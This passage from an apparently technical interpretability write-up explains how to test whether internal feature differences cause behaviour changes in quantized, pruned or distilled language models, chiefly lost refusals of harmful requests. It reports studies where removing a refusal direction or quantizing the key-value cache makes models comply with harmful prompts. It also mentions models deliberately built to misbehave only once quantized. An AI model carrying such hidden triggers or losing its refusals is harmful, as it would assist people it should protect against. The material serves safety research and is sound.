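4. Compute a direction for "about to write a program" in the starting checkpoint and add it to the student. If working programs return, the student can still write them and has stopped choosing to.
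5. Have R1 solve the same problems, and score the Python opening with all three models. If R1 also avoids Python, the student probably copied its preference. If R1 uses Python often and well, imitation is a poor explanation.

In step 3, a changed habit should produce a clear difference before the reply and a smaller one during the program. A large difference during the program would be consistent with a lost ability, but the distilled model could also be doing the same computation in a different way, so the results of step 2 should count as stronger evidence.

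A crosscoder on the student and R1 is worth training only if R1 can do something that neither the student nor its starting checkpoint can. The crosscoder would then help show which of R1's features have no counterpart in the student.

Failure in step 2 is not conclusive either, because a different opening or a few worked examples might bring the ability back. Sreenivas and colleagues' 16-layer student solved 16.8% of a set of school mathematics problems, while Llama 3.1 8B solved 48.6%. After instruction tuning, and with different prompting, the student scored 71.1% on the same set and Llama scored 83.8%. The first gap made the student look much less capable than it was, although the tuning included mathematics and must have taught it something new.

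To tell recovery from new learning, one could give the same brief Python training to the student and to a similar model that never had the ability. If the student reaches the same accuracy with far fewer examples, it had probably kept much of the ability.

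## Testing whether an internal difference causes the behaviour

Suppose a 4-bit copy refuses 40% of harmful requests where the original refuses 60%, and an SAE comparison shows that a feature for dangerous requests is weaker in the copy. The weaker feature may explain the lost refusals, or it may be one of thousands of side effects that don't affect them, and correlation is a poor guide to which. In Kaya's 4-bit copy of Qwen2.5-3B, activations moved further against the refusal direction on jailbreak prompts (1.42) than in the test with a prefilled reply (0.80). Yet compliance did not change significantly on the jailbreak prompts, while harmful replies became more common in the prefilled test.

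To test the feature, a researcher changes it in both models and measures refusal again:

| Model | Change to its activations | Refusal rate if the feature is the cause |
|---|---|---|
| 4-bit copy | Restore the feature's strength from the original | About 60% |
| Original | Insert the feature's strength from the copy | About 40% |
| 4-bit copy | Add random changes of the same size | About 40% |
| Original | Add random changes of the same size | About 60% |

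A feature that causes only part of the change would give intermediate values in the first two rows. Other behaviours should stay the same. An intervention that makes the copy refuse every request would also raise its refusal rate on harmful ones, so the tests also need harmless requests and unrelated tasks.

Restoration adds the missing amount of the feature to the copy's activation:

$$\tilde h_B = h_B + (z_A - z_B)\,d$$

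Here $z_A$ and $z_B$ are the feature's strengths in the original and the copy on the same token, and *d* is the feature's decoder vector. In the toy SAE, the strengths were 2.0 and 1.7, so restoration adds 0.3 × (0.6, 0.8) to the copy's activation of (2.3, 0.9), giving (2.48, 1.14). The rest of the activation, including the part the SAE cannot reconstruct, stays the same. While the copy generates a reply, the original has to process the same tokens to supply $z_A$.

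*Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* (2026) applies the same logic within one model. It runs a prompt once with its trigger intact and once with noise in place of the trigger, then copies single components from each run into the other.

An internal difference may still cause the behaviour even if undoing it doesn't restore the original behaviour. *From Signal Degradation to Computation Collapse* copies activations from the 16-bit model into quantized models on facts that quantization made them get wrong. The 4-bit model responded to correct activations at the tokens naming the fact's subject, but the 2-bit model did not, apparently because its later layers were too damaged to use them.

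### Why steering alone is weak evidence

Steering can produce a behaviour even if the real change in the feature contributed almost nothing to it. Suppose each unit of the danger feature's strength adds 0.1 to the logit for "I". After compression, the logit fell by 0.6 and the feature weakened by 0.3, which explains only 0.03 of the fall, or 5%. Subtracting 10 units of the feature from the original model would lower the logit by 1.0 and make the reply start with "Sure". The steering test would succeed, but only by changing the feature 33 times as much as compression did. A change that large may also take the activation outside its normal range, where later layers can respond in ways they never do on ordinary text.

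In *Restoring Pruned Large Language Models via Lost Component Compensation*, Feng, Zhou and colleagues (2025) studied LLaMA-7B with half its weights pruned. They split the change in each attention head's output into components and added these back one at a time. Some very small components, which they first multiplied by 1,000, improved the head's predictions more than the largest component did. Because these components were amplified so much, the result shows what can help the head but not what pruning took away from it.

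*Towards Understanding and Improving Refusal in Compressed Models via Mechanistic Interpretability* tests the refusal direction in pruned and quantized Llama chat models. Removing the direction made the compressed models comply with many more harmful requests, and adding it made them refuse harmless ones. The direction therefore controls refusal in these models, including in quantized copies where compression had barely rotated it (cosine similarity of at least 0.99 with the original).

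The same paper proposes a repair for pruned models that amplifies one layer's output along the original refusal direction. After magnitude pruning, Llama-2 7B answered 60% of harmful requests, up from 16%. The repair lowered this to about 48%, reversing roughly a quarter of the increase. After pruning with Wanda, the model answered only 17%, but the repair lowered this to about 10%, well below the original 16%. The repair therefore seems to add refusal whether or not pruning removed any. Accuracy on five general benchmarks changed by at most 2 points, but these benchmarks don't measure whether the repaired model refuses harmless requests.

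### Patching features from one model into another

Minder and colleagues used patching to measure how much of the difference between the base and chat versions of Gemma 2 2B their crosscoders had captured. The pair is fine-tuned, but the steps would be the same for a compressed one:

1. Run both models on 512 conversations whose replies the chat model wrote, and record the activations at layer 13.
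2. Pass each pair of activations through the crosscoder to get the feature strengths.
3. Take the base activation and, for a chosen set of features, put the chat decoder's contribution in place of the base decoder's.
4. Run the chat model's remaining layers on the result.
5. Measure the KL divergence between the resulting next-token probabilities and the real chat model's.

With *A* for the base model, *B* for the chat model and *S* for the chosen features, the patched activation is

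$$h_S = h_A + \sum_{i \in S} z_i\,(d_i^B - d_i^A)$$

The paper's formula omits $d_i^A$, although its description of the run with all features implies that this term is subtracted. The omission makes a negligible difference for exclusive features because their base decoder vectors are close to zero.

If $D_0$ is the KL divergence with the unchanged base activation and $D_S$ the divergence after patching, the share of the gap closed is

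$$C(S) = 1 - \frac{D_S}{D_0}$$

Swapping all the features closed 59% of the gap over full replies and 78% over the first nine tokens measured (the second to the tenth of each reply). The two models differ most on those early tokens, where the KL divergence is more than three times the average for the full reply.

The team then took the 3,176 features in the BatchTopK crosscoder whose relative norms leaned most towards the chat model. On the early tokens, the top half closed 50% of the gap and the bottom half 6%, which is good evidence that relative norm identifies features that matter. The bottom half is an imperfect control, because its features probably have more similar decoder vectors in the two models, so swapping them would change the activation less.

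Over full replies, swapping in only the chat model's reconstruction error closed slightly more of the gap than swapping in all the features, consistent with the earlier comparison between a crosscoder and a diff-SAE. On the early tokens, the error did much worse than the features. A simpler intervention, using the real chat activation only at the special tokens that mark conversation turns, did about as well as the top half of the features.

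The experiment only inserts these features, and only into the chat model's own later layers. It does not show that the base model's later layers would respond the same way, or that the chat model would lose the behaviour without them.

### Adding a random control

Suppose $D_0$ is 0.50 and patching 40 candidate features lowers the divergence to 0.30, which closes 1 − 0.30/0.50 = 40% of the gap. The researcher then patches 20 random sets of 40 features, chosen to fire about as often as the candidates and to change the activation by a vector of the same length. If the random sets leave a divergence of 0.46 to 0.52, they close between 8% and −4% of the gap, far less than the candidates do. If they leave a divergence of 0.31 to 0.35, they close 30% to 38%, and almost any features would have done nearly as well as the candidates.

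Feng and colleagues' repair of the pruned LLaMA-7B is a real case of a strong random control. They selected 10% to 25% of the attention heads, trained a correction vector for each and added it to the head's output. The same formula works with accuracy in place of KL divergence:

| Model | Mean accuracy | Share of the gap closed |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 59.99% | 100% |
| Pruned | 54.09% | 0% |
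| Corrections to selected heads | 58.83% | 80% |
| Corrections to random heads | 57.57% | 59% |

Random heads (the last row) did almost three quarters as well as the selected heads, probably because training on instruction data helps wherever the vectors are placed. The result therefore doesn't show that the selected heads account for four fifths of the damage, as the other rows alone would suggest. In one pruned version of LLaMA-13B, the corrected model scored 63.41%, higher than the original's 62.57%, so the corrections must have added something that pruning had not removed.

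A causal test needs more than one random control because the effects of these controls can vary widely. In Kaya's experiment, the real 4-bit quantization error lowered Llama-3.2-3B's compliance with jailbreak prompts by 10.3 points. Three shuffled versions of the error changed it by −7.3, −1.0 and −6.0 points, and three random errors of the same size changed it by +6.5, +0.3 and +0.8. The six controls averaged −1.1 points, but someone who had run only the first shuffled one might have concluded that any error of that size causes most of the drop.

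Most directions drawn at random from the whole activation space may have little effect on later layers, which would make them too weak a control. Random features from the same dictionary are a stricter control. For a compressed model, the best control is probably the set of differences found in a shuffled-error copy whose behaviour is unchanged, because those differences are also caused by rounding.

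### When many small differences share the cause

Rounding changes nearly every feature a little, so there may be no single feature that causes the behaviour. Suppose 200 differences each close 0.3% of the gap in behaviour between the two models when restored alone. If their effects add up, restoring all of them closes 200 × 0.3% = 60% of the gap. If random sets of 200 close only 5%, the group is a cause even though each difference has little effect alone.

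Testing features one at a time would miss a feature that accounts for only 0.3% of the change. If refusal dropped by 20 points, restoring that feature would recover 0.06 points, or 6 requests in 10,000. A paired test needs about 13,000 prompts to detect that, even if restoring the feature never turns a refusal into compliance.

Counting refusals can also hide the effect of restoring a single difference. In the earlier example, compression lowered the logit for "I" from 0.4 to −0.2. If 200 differences contributed 0.003 each, restoring one raises the logit to −0.197 and the reply still starts with "Sure". The reply changes only when the researcher restores at least 67 of them. The researcher can detect each small contribution by measuring the logit instead of the reply.

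**Selecting features by their measured effects can make them look like the cause of a behaviour.** Rounding errors can raise or lower a logit. If 300 differences each lower it by 0.003 and another 100 each raise it by 0.003, the net fall is 0.6. Restoring only the 300 raises the logit by 0.9, which is 150% of the gap. A researcher who selects features this way could therefore appear to repair almost any behaviour. Two safeguards are to select features on half of the prompts and test them on the other half, and to run the same selection on a shuffled-error copy, which shows how far selection alone can move the behaviour.

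Damage often seems to be spread across many layers, at least for average scores, since Hu and Ramachandran usually had to restore about half the layers to recover three quarters of the loss. They also compared two ways of using an extra 0.146 bits per weight. Finer rounding scales throughout the network recovered 33% to 79% of the loss, while restoring the best layers recovered only 3% to 55%. The finer scales recovered more in all eight models tested, and using them didn't require locating the damage.

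### Attempts to trace and repair a lost behaviour

The clearest localization of lost refusals so far concerns the key-value cache, where a model stores the keys and values of earlier tokens while it writes. Xu, Kumarappan and Zhou (2026), in *Alignment Collapse Under KV Cache Quantization*, quantized this cache and left the weights at 16 bits. The table gives the share of the original model's refusals that turned into compliance on 520 harmful prompts:

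| Model and cache precision | Whole cache quantized | Layers 0 and 1 kept at 16 bits | Two layers chosen by attention kept at 16 bits | Finer scales in every layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-7B, 4 bits | 90.3% | 1.9% | 88.9% | 88.2% |
| Mistral-7B, 4 bits | 15.2% | 10.4% | 9.8% | 7.3% |
| Gemma-2-9B, 2 bits | 92.0% | 79.2% | 80.8% | 2.7% |

In Qwen, protecting the first two layers prevented almost all the damage, while protecting two other layers had almost no effect. A separate test did the reverse and quantized only layer 0's cache to 3 bits, which turned 68.8% of refusals into compliance. Together, these results are strong evidence that the damage starts in the earliest layers.

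However, Xu and colleagues had located the source of a general breakdown, not one specific to refusal. At 6 bits, Qwen's perplexity had already risen 1,803-fold, and its instruction-following score had fallen from 69.5% to 16.8%. Mistral is closer to the case that matters for this kind of diffing, because its perplexity rose by only 3%. But the best pair of layers in the table prevented only about a third of Mistral's lost refusals.

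**A component can be essential to a behaviour without being the source of the damage.** Hu and Ramachandran used patching to find where their models compute answers, and the results pointed to the first and last MLPs. Restoring precision in those MLPs recovered at most 13% of the lost score in six of nine models. *Hierarchical Safety Realignment* (2025) repairs pruned vision-language models by restoring neurons in the attention heads that contribute most to safety. This is reasonable for a repair, but a head's importance for safety doesn't show how much pruning damaged it.

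*Perplexity Ranks Activation Quantisers but Understates What They Remove* found that quantizing activations to 4 bits made models worse at retrieving items from the prompt. Patching traced this loss to a few dozen attention heads in three models, with no single head responsible. But random noise of the same size as the quantization error caused damage through the same heads, so they are probably just the heads that retrieval uses. Neither keeping them at 8 bits nor steering them repaired the loss.

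No published study of a weight-quantized or pruned language model appears to have tested a specific SAE or crosscoder feature with restoration, insertion, random controls and checks of other behaviours.

### Calibrating on known changes

When a search finds nothing, the result is hard to interpret unless we know how often the method misses a real cause. Testing the method on models with a known change helps estimate that rate. *Delta-Crosscoder* reports success on all ten of its test models, but a method that missed 26% of such changes would still find all ten about 5% of the time.

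Suppose a researcher thinks there is an even chance that a few features explain a lost behaviour, and the search finds none. If the method detects 80% of comparable known changes and never gives a false alarm, the chance falls to

$$\frac{0.5 \times 0.2}{0.5 \times 0.2 + 0.5} \approx 17\%$$

If it detects only 20%, the chance falls only to 44%, and the search has shown very little.

Changes that researchers plant by fine-tuning are probably easier to find than natural ones. In Delta-Crosscoder's test models, the effect was typically concentrated in one or two features, and the researchers knew which topic to look for. Damage from rounding may be spread across more features, and researchers may not know which topics it affects. A detection rate measured on planted behaviours therefore probably overstates the rate for a compressed model.

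Egashira and colleagues, whom Kaya cites, built models that behave well at full precision and badly once quantized. These models would be a closer match, but the attack deliberately makes the rounding errors combine to produce the bad behaviour, which ordinary rounding does not do.

Most test models have a known behaviour, but the component that causes it is unknown, so they can't be used to check whether a method found the right one. With compression, one can damage a chosen component, for example by rounding one layer to 3 bits and leaving the rest at 16. If this changes the behaviour, the method should point to that layer or to features that its errors affect. Scaling the error down in steps, as Kaya did for whole models, would then show the smallest change that the method can find.

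### What an attribution report should state

- **The pair.** The exact model files, the compression recipe, any rotation and the software. For a distilled model, whether the comparison is with the teacher or the starting checkpoint.
- **The behaviour.** The prompts, the method of scoring, the rate in each model and the variation in a null comparison. Small samples mislead easily. On 150 prompts, a 16-bit conversion of Kaya's 4-bit Qwen2.5-3B seemed to have lost the shift in harmful replies (0.7 points, compared with 4.7 in the 4-bit copy). On all 562 prompts, it showed 4.8 points, compared with 6.2.
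- **The selection.** How many differences the researcher considered, how they chose among them and whether they tested them on new prompts.
- **The causal tests.** The share of the gap closed by restoration and by insertion, with confidence intervals, the layer, the number of features and the size of each intervention relative to the natural change.
- **The controls.** The full range of results from random or shuffled differences, and the effects on other behaviours.
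- **The remainder.** The share of the gap still open, and how much the SAE's or crosscoder's reconstruction error can close.
- **The detection rate.** How often the same procedure finds known changes of similar size.

In a good result for a 4-bit copy, restoring 200 features at layer 12 might recover 60% of the lost refusals on new prompts (95% interval 51% to 69%), and inserting the copy's values for those features into the original model might produce 45% of the loss. Restoring each of 20 matched random sets would recover between −4% and 9%. Refusal of harmless requests would change by less than 1 point, no single feature would recover more than 1%, and 40% of the loss would remain unexplained.
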